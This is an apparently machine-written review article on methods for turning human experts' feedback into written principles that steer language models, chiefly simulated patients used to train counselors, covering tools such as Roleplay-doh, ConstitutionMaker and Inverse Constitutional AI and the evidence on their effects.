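# Eliciting principles from human experts to steer language models: methods, study designs and evidence of effect

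## What expert principles are and why simulated patients need them

Expert principles are short written rules that record how a specialist has seen people behave and steer a language model to behave the same way. Researchers have studied them most closely in *simulated patients*, which are language models that play a person seeking help so that novice counselors can practise before they counsel real people.

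Such a rule usually starts from a reply that an expert finds unrealistic. *Roleplay-doh* (Louie, Nandi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a tool for turning a counselor's comments on a simulated patient's replies into rules, illustrates this with an invented exchange. The patient has told a counselor about lost sleep, low energy and a sense of failing a lot of people. The counselor replies that the patient is failing nobody and is a great person, very capable and energetic. The patient agrees at once and adds, "I feel a lot better now due to your kind words." An experienced counselor objects that praise does not persuade real patients or cheer them up so quickly. The objection is turned into a rule: "Respond to encouraging words with hesitation, doubting their significance." A simulated patient that follows this rule might answer the same praise with "I don't know... Am I really a great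 person?"

The rule is a *principle*: a short instruction in ordinary language that says how the model should behave, often with a condition for when it applies. Here the condition is that someone offers encouragement, and the behavior is to hesitate. Other principles have no condition. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) collected 79 principles that designers and engineers wrote for their own chatbots, including "Limit responses to 20 words," which applies at every turn. A condition may depend on the user's last message, the whole conversation so far, or what the chatbot is about to do. Conditional principles demand more of a model because it has to judge whether the condition is met as well as what to do. The full list of principles that a model receives is its *constitution*.

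A *scenario-only prompt* describes the patient's situation and traits but contains no constitution, so the model has to infer how the patient would behave. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) lists some of the thirty simulated patients in a counseling course, including Katrina, a 24-year-old woman with depression and suicidal thoughts. She plays down how serious the thoughts are, hesitates to accept help and opens up gradually when she meets empathy. Most of this is scenario, but the last trait is close to a principle because it ties her behavior to something the counselor does. The two kinds of prompt therefore differ in degree, and any comparison between them depends on how much of the patient's conduct the scenario specifies.

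### From coached actors to language models

Howard Barrows, a neurologist and medical educator at the University of Southern California, introduced simulated patients in 1963, after students told him that they wanted to try out their skills before using them on live patients. He called the people who played the part "programmed patients", according to *Standardized Patients in Medical Education*, a review of the literature. The later name was *standardized patient*, meaning a person whom a teacher has carefully coached to present the symptoms, history and manner of a real case. *Impact of Standardized Patient Programs on Pre-clinical Medical Students' Clinical Readiness* emphasizes consistency, because every student should meet the same patient. Barrows thought that such people might be better than real patients for teaching, since they could serve more students and present a wider range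 of difficulties.

Psychiatry also adopted the method, with professional actors, volunteers and recovered patients playing the roles, as *Postgraduate trainees as simulated patients in psychiatric training* reports. The terminology shifted for decades. In *Minimum standards and development perspectives for the use of simulated patients*, a committee of German medical educators uses "simulated patient" for teaching and "standardized patient" for examinations, both referring to humans. Writers on language models use "simulated patient" for the model, though some prefer "client" or "AI patient", and keep "standardized patient" for the coached human.

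*The Evolution From Standardized to Virtual Patients in Medical Education* describes how medical schools gradually adopted virtual patients, and how the COVID-19 pandemic sped this up by forcing schools to arrange patient encounters at a distance. The older programs relied on dialogue tailored to one setting, which limited what a student could practise. A language model can answer whatever the student types and can take on a new case from a paragraph of text. But while actors get coaching from a teacher who knows how such patients behave, a model with a scenario-only prompt gets the case without any guidance on how to play it.

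### The patient who is too easy to help

Counselors who talked to simulated patients without principles told Louie and colleagues that the patients were too articulate, too forthcoming and too willing to accept suggestions. They said that getting a real patient to share can be "as challenging as pulling teeth". One remarked that patients show hopelessness through how they speak rather than announcing it. The simulated patients talked freely even when some counselors had written "reluctant" or "not talkative" into the scenario. The experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) similarly objected that a simulated patient used to train peer supporters was overly agreeable, discussed topics superficially and wrote with better grammar than people in distress do.

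Newer systems still have this problem. *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports a persistent finding that simulated patients disclose too readily, accept a therapist's reframing of their problems without resistance, and resolve the core issue within a single session. Real patients, by its account, are selective about what they disclose. Someone may talk freely about bad sleep but avoid childhood memories, and what they are willing to discuss changes as trust grows. Constant resistance would be just as unrealistic as none. This is a reason to give simulated patients conditional rules, which can specify when to resist, rather than a general instruction to be difficult.

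Simulated patients can also be too fluent in describing their own problems, and *Words Caught in the Heart* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Developers often build a simulated patient from a clinical case description, in which a professional has already connected the person's experiences, beliefs and habits into an account of what is wrong. The real patient may grasp only part of that account, but a model with all of it in the prompt tends to recite it. In the paper's example, a person who is only beginning to notice her habit of belittling her own achievements will not explain the habit. She is more likely to say, "Whenever someone praises me, I feel uncomfortable." A counselor can work out the pattern from remarks like this, but has no chance to do so if the simulated patient names it at the start.

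This matters because the patient's reply is the trainee's feedback. In the opening exchange, a novice offered quick reassurance and the patient recovered at once. A trainee who practises on such patients may well conclude that reassurance works, and gets little practice at repairing a mistake, holding a boundary or staying with someone who is pushing back. Developers also test AI therapists on simulated patients, and a compliant patient makes the therapist look better than it is. *The Average Patient* (2026) argues that simulated patients also resemble one another too closely, so that each transcript can look plausible while the group lacks the range that clinicians meet. A principle that teaches a patient to hesitate does not widen that range if every patient is given the same one.

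### From a constitution for everyone to rules for one role

The idea of steering a model with a written list comes from work on general assistants. In *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a harmless assistant without human labels for harm by having the model criticize and revise its own answers using about ten principles. They called the list a constitution partly to emphasize that whoever deploys a general AI system chooses some principles for it, even if those principles stay hidden. They had picked theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and a footnote recommended that later principles suit the model's intended use and the place where people would use it. Anthropic went on to write constitutions for general use. The one it published in 2023 was a list that drew on sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights, as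 Fortune (2026) reports. The company has since replaced the list with a long document that gives reasons. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the document, explains that rules can fail in situations nobody foresaw, while a model that understands their purpose can generalize. It adds that the document is for general-access models and that some specialized models do not fully fit it.

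In the tool built by Petridis and colleagues, users write a constitution for a single chatbot, such as a chemistry tutor or a travel agent, and the principles go into the prompt rather than into training. Louie and colleagues then had a specialist write the principles for a single simulated patient. A general constitution could not do this job, because principles such as those in a declaration of human rights don't describe how a depressed 24-year-old woman answers a compliment. Behavior that suits an assistant can even be wrong for a simulated patient, since an assistant should be helpful and clear, and a believable patient is often neither. Anthropic's concern about brittle rules still applies to some extent, though a practice session on one case involves fewer unexpected situations than public use of an assistant.

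### Why the rules have to come from experts

Privacy makes it hard to train a model on real sessions, which would be the obvious way to teach it how patients talk. For *GEMCo*, Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) obtained 124 real counseling conversations by e-mail, all from people who had given informed consent and could withdraw it. Although the counseling service removed identifying details before the researchers saw them, the team publishes only aggregate statistics about these conversations. It instead releases 86 conversations that counselors invented or conducted with trained role-players. According to the team's survey of other collections, access to the large archive of Crisis Text Line, an American support service, is restricted. Of the open English collections, one consists of chats by paid crowdworkers and another of demonstration sessions. A developer who relies on public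 data therefore works mostly with conversations in which people were acting.

Expert judgment could replace transcripts. The standard way to train a model on human judgment is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies and the model learns from their choices. Bai and colleagues say this usually requires tens of thousands of comparisons. At one a minute, twenty thousand would take a counselor more than 330 hours, and each would record only which reply was better, not why. Experts also tire of such work. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for twelve weeks while it built a chatbot to advise teachers. The teaching experts complained of fatigue with repetitive tasks, and some were uneasy about seeing their knowledge absorbed into training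 data. Written comments take less work and include the expert's reasons.

A counselor may struggle to write the prompt alone. In the best-known study of this problem, *Why Johnny can't prompt* (2023), ten people tried to build a tutorial chatbot on GPT-3. Most were programmers of some kind, and none was an AI expert. They tried things as they occurred to them and struggled to make steady progress. AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with co-author Qian Yang, adds that participants were polite to the model, as they would be to a person, and disliked repeating an instruction even after hearing that repetition helped.

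Some of this is dated, since current models need far less careful prompting than GPT-3 did. Petridis and colleagues describe a more lasting difficulty, because it lies with the writer. They watched eight professionals, all with experience of prompting, and found that writing a principle takes two steps. The writer first has to put a reaction into words, then turn those words into an instruction that states what should happen and when. A counselor can know at once that a reply is wrong and still struggle to say what is wrong with it. Researchers have often sat with the expert and edited the prompt themselves afterwards, but then every revision has to wait for the researcher. Principle elicitation, which is any procedure for turning an expert's knowledge into written principles, tries to remove that wait.

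### Terms used in the studies

Researchers usually test whether principles improve a simulated patient by asking counselors to rate it on a 7-point scale, with 7 the highest, on questions such as how authentic it seems or whether it is ready for trainees. Louie and colleagues modeled their questions on ones that medical schools use for standardized patients. Researchers then average the scores, which treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, though nobody can be sure that it is. If a patient already averages close to 7, a better one also has little room to score higher.

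In a *within-subjects* study, every participant judges every version. This cancels out differences in personal strictness, so a harsh counselor who gives 3 and 4 and a generous one who gives 6 and 7 both report a difference of one point. However, participants who see both versions may guess which one the researchers hope will win. *Blinding* guards against this by keeping raters from knowing which version they are judging. A counselor who has just written the principles cannot be blind to them, so researchers also bring in third-party raters, who read the transcripts in random order and without labels.

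An *ablation* removes one part of a system and measures what changes. The scenario-only prompt is an ablation of a prompt that contains both a scenario and principles. A comparison that removes several parts at once cannot show which of them caused a difference. For example, Petridis and colleagues compared their full tool with a version that lacked both the choice among several candidate replies and the features that turn feedback into principles.

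Studies also need to measure how well raters agree with one another, and raw agreement is misleading because some of it happens by chance. Two counselors who each call nine patients in ten realistic at random will agree on about 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An *agreement coefficient* corrects for this. A common one, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, the two random counselors would score about 0, and raters who disagree more than expected by chance score below 0. For numerical scores, many researchers prefer the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between patients rather than from differences between raters or noise. A low value doesn't necessarily mean the raters were careless, since two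 counselors who have worked with different kinds of patients can each judge consistently and still disagree about which simulation is realistic.

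## Eliciting principles from experts

Most elicitation tools work as a loop. The expert chats with a chatbot and reacts to one of its replies, and a separate prompt turns the reaction into a rule. The tool adds the rule to the chatbot's prompt, and the expert rewinds the conversation to see whether the new reply is better. Researchers have varied nearly every part of this loop, including what the expert reacts to, which case the expert has in mind and whether a colleague must agree with the result.

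### From reaction to rule

Petridis and colleagues built ConstitutionMaker at Google to help people customize a chatbot. It shows three candidate replies at every turn, because the professionals the team first watched had trouble thinking of ways to improve a passable reply. The user can give a candidate *kudos* (say what is good about it), *critique* it, or *rewrite* it. For kudos and critiques, a model suggests three reasons, and the user picks one or types another. Another prompt then turns the reason and the conversation so far into a principle. After a rewrite, the model first describes how the old and new replies differ, then uses that description to write a principle. Earlier prompts that skipped the description captured the difference less well.

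One participant told a vacation-planning chatbot that she was going to Japan for a week, and it immediately produced a seven-day itinerary. She objected that the reply ignored the user's interests, and the tool turned her objection into a rule: when the user mentions a location, ask what they are interested in before providing an itinerary. To her critique of a single reply, the tool added a condition (the user has named a place) and an action (ask first), both of which people found hard to supply when they wrote principles unaided. She said that the tool put her thoughts into words "a little bit better than I could".

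The team tested the tool with 14 professionals at a large technology company, who had all written at least a few prompts. Each spent 20 minutes writing principles with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes with a simpler version that showed one reply at a time and had users write every principle themselves. They worked on two chatbots, one that planned vacations and one that planned meals, and the researchers balanced the order of the two versions. Twelve of the 14 preferred the full tool. They also wrote more principles with it, an average of 6.78 per chatbot compared with 4.42. The table shows their ratings on a 7-point scale. It also includes ratings from 25 counselors, whom Louie and colleagues later asked to rate the same statements about their own tool, Roleplay-doh.

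| Statement | ConstitutionMaker | Stripped-down version | Roleplay-doh |
|---|---|---|---|
| My rules can effectively guide the chatbot | 5.79 | 4.00 | 6.04 |
| Turning my feedback into rules was easy | 5.86 | 3.93 | 6.12 |
| I could write rules quickly and efficiently | 5.86 | 3.64 | 6.30 |
| I had to work hard mentally | 3.00 | 5.21 | 3.20 |

The differences between the two versions of ConstitutionMaker were statistically significant on all four statements, but not on a fifth about whether the tool helped people think of more diverse rules (p = 0.06). The counselors gave somewhat higher ratings than ConstitutionMaker's users on the first three statements but reported slightly more mental effort. They had no second tool to compare with, so their ratings show that they liked Roleplay-doh but not how much the conversion step helped. Both sets of ratings also measure how people felt about writing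 the rules, and Petridis and colleagues did not ask outsiders whether the finished chatbots were better.

The origin of the principles is more informative than the ratings. Of the 95 principles participants produced with the full tool, 40 came from kudos, 28 from critiques, 13 from rewrites and 14 from writing by hand. In 37 of the 40 kudos, the user picked one of the model's suggested reasons, but users wrote 20 of the 28 critiques themselves. Altogether, 45 of the 95 principles began as a reason the model had proposed for liking or disliking its own reply.

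That may not matter for a vacation planner, but it's a problem when the aim is to capture something the model does not know. A participant who disliked a terse answer about pizzerias could not say why until he read the suggestions, which gave him "at least one of many potential reasons". The suggestions may have uncovered his reason or replaced it. If they replaced an expert's reason, the model's guess would go into the constitution under the expert's name.

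Seeing several replies also changed what people wrote rules about. With the stripped-down version, they mostly wrote rules to correct mistakes. One said, "If it's already doing the right thing it doesn't need a rule from me." When they saw three replies, they usually looked for the best one and praised it, which produced rules for behavior they might otherwise have taken for granted.

### Adapting the tool for counselors

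Roleplay-doh keeps the three kinds of feedback but shows only one reply at a time. Louie and colleagues reasoned that a counselor can tell when a reply is unlike a real patient's without seeing alternatives, and that a single reply keeps the exchange closer to an ordinary conversation. Counselors explain their kudos and critiques in their own words, and a "Convert" button next to each comment sends it to a model. Each conversion prompt contains an instruction, one worked example, and then the new conversation with the counselor's feedback. The prompts differ in what the counselor supplies and what the model must return.

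| Feedback | What the counselor supplies | What the model returns | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kudos | A good reply and the reason it is good | A principle that would keep such replies coming | GPT-3.5 |
| Critique | A bad reply and the reason it is bad | A principle that would resolve the complaint, with sample rewrites if useful | GPT-3.5 |
| Rewrite | A bad reply and a better version | A description of the key difference, then a principle based on it | GPT-4 |

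The worked example is the exchange about praise that opened the previous section. The critique prompt uses the patient's sudden recovery and the objection to it. The kudos prompt uses the hesitant reply and explains that this self-doubt fits the rest of the conversation. The rewrite prompt gives both replies without an explanation, so the model has to infer that the better one makes the patient "more hesitant to adopt positive thoughts". All three examples end in the same, identically worded principle about encouraging words. The prompts describe the patient as an "actor" and instruct the model to write a principle that would help if it were playing the part.

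Louie and colleagues developed these prompts through a good deal of testing, but a single example can still make a model's output resemble it. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), a randomized study with more than 90 novice counselors, reused top-rated patients from Roleplay-doh and lists among their principles a rule nearly identical to the one about encouraging words. A constitution does not show whether a counselor thought of a rule or the model copied it from the example in its prompt. Developers who want to know can keep the original comment next to each principle.

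### Recalling a case or imagining one

In the pilot, six counselors from 7 Cups, an online peer-support platform, started from a shared scenario about a person who feels lonely after work. They found the tool easy to use but were confused about what to aim for. They had supported many kinds of people, who all responded differently, so a "realistic" patient could be almost anyone. In the main study, the researchers therefore asked each counselor to recall a person who had been hard to support and try to recreate that case.

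To aid recall, the interface prompts the counselor for the person's backstory, whether they had sought help before, their emotional state and what made the conversation difficult. It also tells counselors to choose another case if the topic was self-harm or suicide, because the researchers did not plan to train novices on such scenarios at this stage. The counselor then chats with the patient for ten minutes without principles and for another thirty while adding them.

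An expert who has a specific person in mind can compare each reply with their memory of that person. But nobody else has met the person, so a colleague can judge only whether the patient is plausible. The instruction also selects for difficult cases, and Louie and colleagues warn against generalizing from the resulting principles to all patients.

*CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese benchmark that tests AI counselors on simulated patients, started from written records instead. The researchers collected more than 1,500 published counseling cases, used GPT-4o to sort the details under headings such as family environment, life experiences and current concerns, and had two psychologists correct the results against the original descriptions. They kept 500 profiles, chosen for a spread of problems, ages and personalities. A second expert can read the same profile and check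 the first expert's work. But neither expert has seen how this particular person talks, so their principles draw on what they know about similar people.

### One author or two who must agree

The two projects produced similar numbers of principles per patient by very different means.

| | Roleplay-doh | CARE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25 counselors | 10 psychologists from a clinic |
| Patients | 25 | 500 |
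| Source of the case | The counselor's memory | A published case |
| Principles per patient | Median 5, from 1 to 10 | Average 5, at most 22 |
| When the work ends | When the session's time is up | When two psychologists accept the simulation |

In CARE-Bench, a psychologist reads a patient's profile, chats with Qwen2.5-Max playing that patient, and comments on anything especially good or bad. A model converts the comments into principles, as in Roleplay-doh. Two psychologists check each profile, and work on it continues until both find the simulation good enough. With ten psychologists, that averages about 100 profiles each.

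The rules depend heavily on the profile. A child with limited language should be brief and direct. A patient who is closed to new ideas, disagreeable and anxious should first stubbornly reject suggestions, assuming that the counselor does not understand, and later reveal some helplessness. Shared rules also require every patient to keep replies within 50 words and not to be overly self-aware, ask for help unprompted or keep thanking the counselor. Psychologists also annotated a speaking style for each profile. A CARE-Bench patient therefore receives more guidance than the average of five suggests, whereas Roleplay-doh's counselors had to write even basic rules about brevity themselves.

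Requiring two psychologists to agree should catch rules that reflect one person's peculiar experience. But the psychologists agreed on the simulation as a whole rather than on each rule, and Wang and colleagues don't report how often a pair disagreed at first. All ten psychologists also came from the same clinic and may share its habits. When one person writes the rules alone, odd ones stay in, which suits a simulation of one remembered person but is a drawback if the patient is supposed to be typical. The 25 counselors' constitutions contradicted one another in places, and a panel would have had to choose a side or write separate patients.

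Louie and colleagues required counselors to stop giving feedback before the conversation had reached a natural end, so the count of five does not mean that experts run out of things to say. They caution that the 123 principles are not exhaustive.

Counselors edited 14 of those 123 principles (11.4 percent) by hand. Most of them praised the conversion, and one liked not "needing to word it perfectly". The low editing rate could mean that the model usually captured what the counselor meant, or that a well-phrased rule is easy to accept when time is short. One of ConstitutionMaker's users thought that a generated principle was about "50% of the way there" and was glad to finish it himself. Writing every principle by hand would avoid this doubt but take more effort, as the stripped-down version of ConstitutionMaker showed.

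### Near-duplicates and rules of the wrong size

The feedback loop can stall. When one counselor found that the patient did not always follow the feedback and gave it again, the tool produced principles "a little too similar" to the existing ones. Roleplay-doh generates a new principle from every comment and cannot recognize when a comment repeats an earlier one or is meant to amend an existing principle.

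For example, one constitution from the pilot has four principles for a lonely patient. Two specify short replies, one in short, incomplete sentences and the other in no more than three sentences. The other two begin with the patient expressing loneliness and specify more detail or context. Each pair could be merged into one principle, and the first pair is in tension with the second.

Other counselors struggled to generalize. One found it hard to frame feedback "in an overarching way" when it was prompted by a particular part of one reply. The conversion prompt is meant to turn specific comments into general principles, but when its output was imprecise, counselors had to correct the general wording themselves, which was the task they found hard. Louie and colleagues suggest giving users templates based on successful feedback, merging overlapping principles, and letting the expert move between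 the specific comment and the general rule.

Petridis and colleagues saw some rules that were too broad and others that were too narrow. A participant writing rules by hand told the meal planner to "Be cognizant of the user's dietary preferences", by which he meant that it should ask about preferences and allergies before planning a meal. Vague rules like this one often changed nothing. ConstitutionMaker sometimes turned feedback into rules that were too narrow. One user liked that the vacation planner had been gathering information and praised its question about budget. ConstitutionMaker turned this praise into a rule to ask about the budget before suggesting anything, which made the chatbot worse because it then asked only about the budget.

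Rules could also conflict because their author wanted different things at different times. One participant asked for at least ten recommendations when he was looking for hotels, then for exactly one when he wanted to decide, and the chatbot alternated between the two. Another participant proposed going through a whole conversation as a user before reviewing it as a designer. This seems sensible for a simulated patient, because a counselor can hardly judge from a single reply whether trust is growing at a believable pace. However, the expert must then sit through everything that follows an early mistake.

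### Writing rules in a group

Experts can also settle their differences while they write. In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) spent fifteen weeks observing 19 workshops that OpenAI organized with nine mental-health clinicians. The clinicians were writing rules for how an assistant should answer people who raise mental-health problems, so they were describing good help rather than a believable patient. Much of what happened would probably apply to either task. Discussion became richer once the group looked at example conversations. For instance, a message about dark thoughts led one clinician to say that the model should ask how severe they were, another to propose a rating scale for safety, and a third to add a question about what the person could pay for therapy.

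The group also lost a lot of time to wording, which the facilitators thought a language model could tidy up afterwards. The clinicians often resolved disagreements quickly, but they had no model that followed their draft, so they could not test whether a rule worked. One remarked that a rule that sounds good "may have an unanticipated consequence". ConstitutionMaker and Roleplay-doh let people test their rules on a model.

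Feng and colleagues then built PolicyPad, a shared document in which several experts draft rules while each tests the current version in a private side panel. When the group edits one of the model's replies, the system proposes a rule that would have produced the edited version, a feature adapted from the two earlier tools. In a test with 22 experts in mental health and law, each group used both PolicyPad and a simpler tool. The policies written with PolicyPad contained more that was new, relative to the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic, than those written with the simpler tool. Novelty is a reasonable sign that experts contributed something developers had missed, though a new rule can be a bad one.

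The developers whom Szymanski and colleagues followed reached a similar view about the value of groups. They needed criteria for a language model to use in judging advice to teachers, and they drafted a first set themselves. A project manager guessed that these would rate six out of ten and that experts could raise them to nine. The team judged from experience that workshops would draw more out of the teaching experts than asking each to write criteria alone, but nobody compared the two methods.

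### Inferring principles from choices

All these methods need an expert who is willing to talk about replies. Another route starts from choices that people have already made. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, take a set of paired replies, each with a label for the one that somebody preferred, and look for a short constitution that would lead a model to make the same choices. Formally, they seek the constitution c that maximizes

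agreement(pₒ, pₘ(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n,

where pₒ stands for the original choices, pₘ(c) for the choices a model makes when it judges by c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two coincide.

The algorithm has five steps. A model proposes principles that might explain the choice in each pair. A second program groups similar proposals, using numerical representations of their meaning, and the algorithm keeps one at random from each group. A model then applies every remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first reply, the second or neither. Finally, the algorithm discards principles that are relevant to fewer than a tenth of the pairs or that do not help, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top n.

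The method needs little data. In one test, GPT-4o derived constitutions from 65 pairs in AlpacaEval, a collection of human judgments about general-purpose answers, and then judged 65 new pairs. The constitution made little difference because the model's choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences. The researchers then reversed every label. The model's choices matched the reversed labels 27 percent of the time without a constitution and 66 percent with one, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same constitutions. The reversed test may be more relevant to simulated patients, because a counselor may prefer a guarded, ungrammatical reply, which a model trained as an assistant tends not to produce.

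Findeis and colleagues also derived constitutions for two individual users, one from 9 choices and the other from 12. Each constitution helped to reproduce its own user's choices but not the other's. The researchers had too few choices to set any aside for a test on new pairs, so the result shows only that a few rules can describe a person's past judgments.

In ablations, removing the testing and filtering steps hurt the algorithm's performance most. ConstitutionMaker and Roleplay-doh have no comparable step. Their users check a rule by looking at the next reply or two, so a rule like the one about budgets can pass at first and do harm later. Yet each time a counselor rewrites a reply, the original and the rewrite form a pair in which the preferred reply is known. An elicitation tool could save these pairs and test each new principle against all of them. This would also expose duplicates,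 because two versions of the same rule would produce the same choices across the pairs.

The method cannot show why somebody chose a reply. Findeis and colleagues point out that different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well. A principle can also predict a choice without having influenced it. Some of their constitutions for AlpacaEval included a preference for verbose or redundant answers. The annotators probably never followed such a rule, and may have chosen longer answers for other merits.

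### Starting from stated reasons

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with the nonsense message "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One reply apologizes for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other names the two unfamiliar words and politely asks for context. An annotator preferred the second, writing that the first seemed "a little snarky" and dismissive, so the right principle concerns tone. A model that saw only the choice might instead infer a taste for detail.

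Their method, Grounded Constitutional AI, therefore starts from people's written reasons. *Contextual* principles come from annotators' explanations of why they preferred one reply to another. *General* principles come from survey answers about how AI should behave, which people wrote before using the models. The method includes general principles because annotators rarely comment on dangers that an already well-behaved model does not present.

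A model first rewrites each reason or survey answer as one or more general principles. This is much the same operation as converting a counselor's critique. The algorithm then groups similar principles, and a model summarizes the five most central ones in each group, instead of picking one at random as Inverse Constitutional AI does. For survey answers, the grouping method also tries to keep minority views represented. Contextual principles then earn a score for how well they predict the annotators' choices:

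score = correct votes / (relevant pairs + 9)

Adding 9 to the denominator penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that is right on all three pairs it applies to scores 3/12, or 0.25, while one that is right on 210 pairs out of 300 scores 210/309, or 0.68. Survey answers have no choices to predict, so the algorithm ranks those groups by how tightly their members cluster, as a rough sign of consensus. The final constitution contained five principles of each kind.

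Bell and colleagues showed 51 people this constitution next to one inferred by Inverse Constitutional AI. Forty-one preferred the grounded one for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. On moral grounding, 43 favored it and 2 favored the inferred one, with 6 ties. When another 50 people rated principles from both lists one at a time, without seeing either list as a whole, there was no significant difference on most questions, and the inferred principles scored slightly higher on fairness, at 4.33 to 4.08 out of 5. The inferred list is repetitive, with several principles about clear structure or detailed answers. Each principle is unobjectionable, but the list leaves out safety and honesty, which readers notice only when they see all of it. Anyone who has experts approve principles one by one should therefore also show them the complete constitution.

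The researchers also trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, one on each constitution. The copies scored almost the same on a broad test of knowledge (62.4 and 62.1 percent) and on a test of social bias (42.3 and 42.7 percent). But on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, 11 percent of the grounded model's answers contained harmful or violent suggestions, by the researchers' own coding, compared with 37 percent of the other model's.

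The stated reasons may not fully explain these results, because the grounded constitution also drew on the survey, which the inferred one did not. All 70 survey responses that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favored the grounded constitution, and its general half was meant to supply principles on those subjects. A fair test of reasons would compare two constitutions built from the same preference data, with and without the annotators' explanations. The flurk example is still a good argument for asking counselors why, since an answer takes only one sentence and rules out many wrong guesses.

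However principles are elicited, the same list can lead to different choices depending on how it is applied. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied constitutions from Inverse Constitutional AI in two ways. In one, a model read the whole list and chose between two replies. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority determined the choice. The two procedures agreed on only 73 percent of the pairs. Filtering out weak principles early and rewriting doubtful ones using examples where they had failed raised agreement to 78 percent, but made the constitutions only about one percentage point better at reproducing people's choices. Clifford and colleagues conclude that a constitution is not yet a decision rule, because it does not specify which principle takes priority when two conflict. The constitution for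 the lonely patient in the pilot has this gap. It calls for replies of at most three sentences and for more detail about the loneliness, so the model has to choose which to satisfy at every turn.

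## Adding principles to the prompt and checking that the model follows them

Roleplay-doh puts a counselor's whole constitution into the prompt, and the model must work out which principles matter for the patient's next line. GPT-4 failed at this about one time in five, so Louie and colleagues added a step that tests each draft reply and rewrites it if necessary. This adherence check improved the replies that had gone wrong, though by less than the paper's abstract suggests, and newer models may need it less.

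### Assembling the prompt

The prompt begins with a short description of the task, which is to write the patient's next message in a conversation with a therapist on a peer-counseling platform. The counselor's scenario and principles follow, under a heading that marks them as instructions for the patient. The conversation so far comes next, and the prompt ends with the label "Patient Response", after which the model writes the message.

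The model plays the patient by continuing a transcript. A more common design gives the model a standing instruction that it is the patient, but in early tests of that design, GPT-4 sometimes stopped playing the patient and answered like a helpful assistant. Having it complete a transcript reduced the problem.

The tool rebuilds the prompt at every turn, so a new principle takes effect in the next reply. Testing a principle this quickly would be impossible if it had to be trained into the model. The drawback is that the prompt always contains every principle. For example, a rule about how to receive suggestions is still there when the therapist asks about the patient's family, and the model has to recognize that the rule does not apply.

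### How GPT-4's replies fell short

To test how well the prompt worked, four of the paper's co-authors each held one practice conversation with each of four simulated patients from the pilot. After each conversation, the co-author rated every patient reply from 1 to 5 for how well it followed the principles and suited the dialogue. Of the 276 replies in the 16 conversations, they rated 55 (20 percent) as "moderately" satisfying or worse, an average of 3.4 per conversation.

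The figure is rough. Only one person rated each reply, and a second rater might not have picked the same 55. A stricter or looser cutoff would also have changed the count. The co-authors were not counselors, although seeing whether a reply has broken a written rule takes little clinical training. They found three kinds of errors.

GPT-4 had trouble following the constitution when it was long or when a single principle contained several requirements. For example, a reply can easily meet most but not all of the requirements in one counselor's principle for a lonely patient. The principle calls for replies of one to three sentences, sometimes ungrammatical. Replies can be longer when the patient is telling a story, and in those she should criticize herself directly.

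Some replies broke no principle but were awkward at that point in the conversation. For example, no counselor had written a rule against greeting someone twice, and one patient began a reply in the middle of a session with "Hi, A. Yes that's exactly what I mean."

A model may apply a conditional principle even when its condition isn't met. For example, one simulated patient was supposed to hesitate when encouraged, but she also hesitated when nobody had encouraged her. This error is particularly damaging in a training tool, because trainees can't learn how encouragement affects a patient who hesitates regardless of what they say.

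Louie and colleagues do not report how many of the 55 replies belonged to each kind.

### The two-stage check

GPT-4 drafts a reply and then checks it in two further calls. In the first, the model turns the principles into yes/no questions and adds some of its own. In the second, it answers the questions and rewrites the reply if any answer is "No". The researchers split the check in two because the model answered less reliably when the input was long. They refined the prompts on 20 faulty replies from the early studies.

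In an invented exchange illustrating the principle about encouraging words, the therapist asks, "How long have you been sleeping badly?" and GPT-4 drafts the patient's reply, "I don't know... does it really matter?" The patient hesitates, as the principle requires, but the therapist has offered no encouragement.

In the first stage, the model receives the principles, the therapist's message and the draft, and rewrites the principles as yes-or-no questions. If a principle is conditional, the question keeps the condition. For example, the principle that the patient should respond to encouraging words with hesitation becomes a two-part question about whether the therapist offered encouraging words and, if so, whether the patient responds with hesitation. The model splits an unconditional principle with several requirements into separate questions, so "Respond in short sentences and avoid terms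 like 'anxious'" becomes one question about length and another about vocabulary. All the questions must be phrased so that "Yes" is the desirable answer.

The model may also add up to two general questions, on matters like relevance, and up to two about specific faults it finds in the draft. These must not assume how a patient ought to behave. The paper's example of a criterion to avoid is "The patient should be appreciative of the therapist's help", because it would bring back the compliance that the counselor was trying to remove.

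In the second stage, the model also sees the scenario and the full conversation. It answers each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A", the last for any question that does not fit the situation. For the sleep question, the results might look like this:

| Question | Origin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply consistent with the conversation so far? | Fixed part of the prompt | Yes |
| Did the therapist offer encouragement, and if so, does the patient hesitate? | The counselor's principle | N/A |
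| Does the reply say how long the patient has slept badly? | Added by the model | No |

The single "No" leads to a rewrite, perhaps "A couple of months, I guess. It's got worse lately." If the therapist had offered praise and the patient had cheered up at once, the answer to the question based on the principle itself would have been "No".

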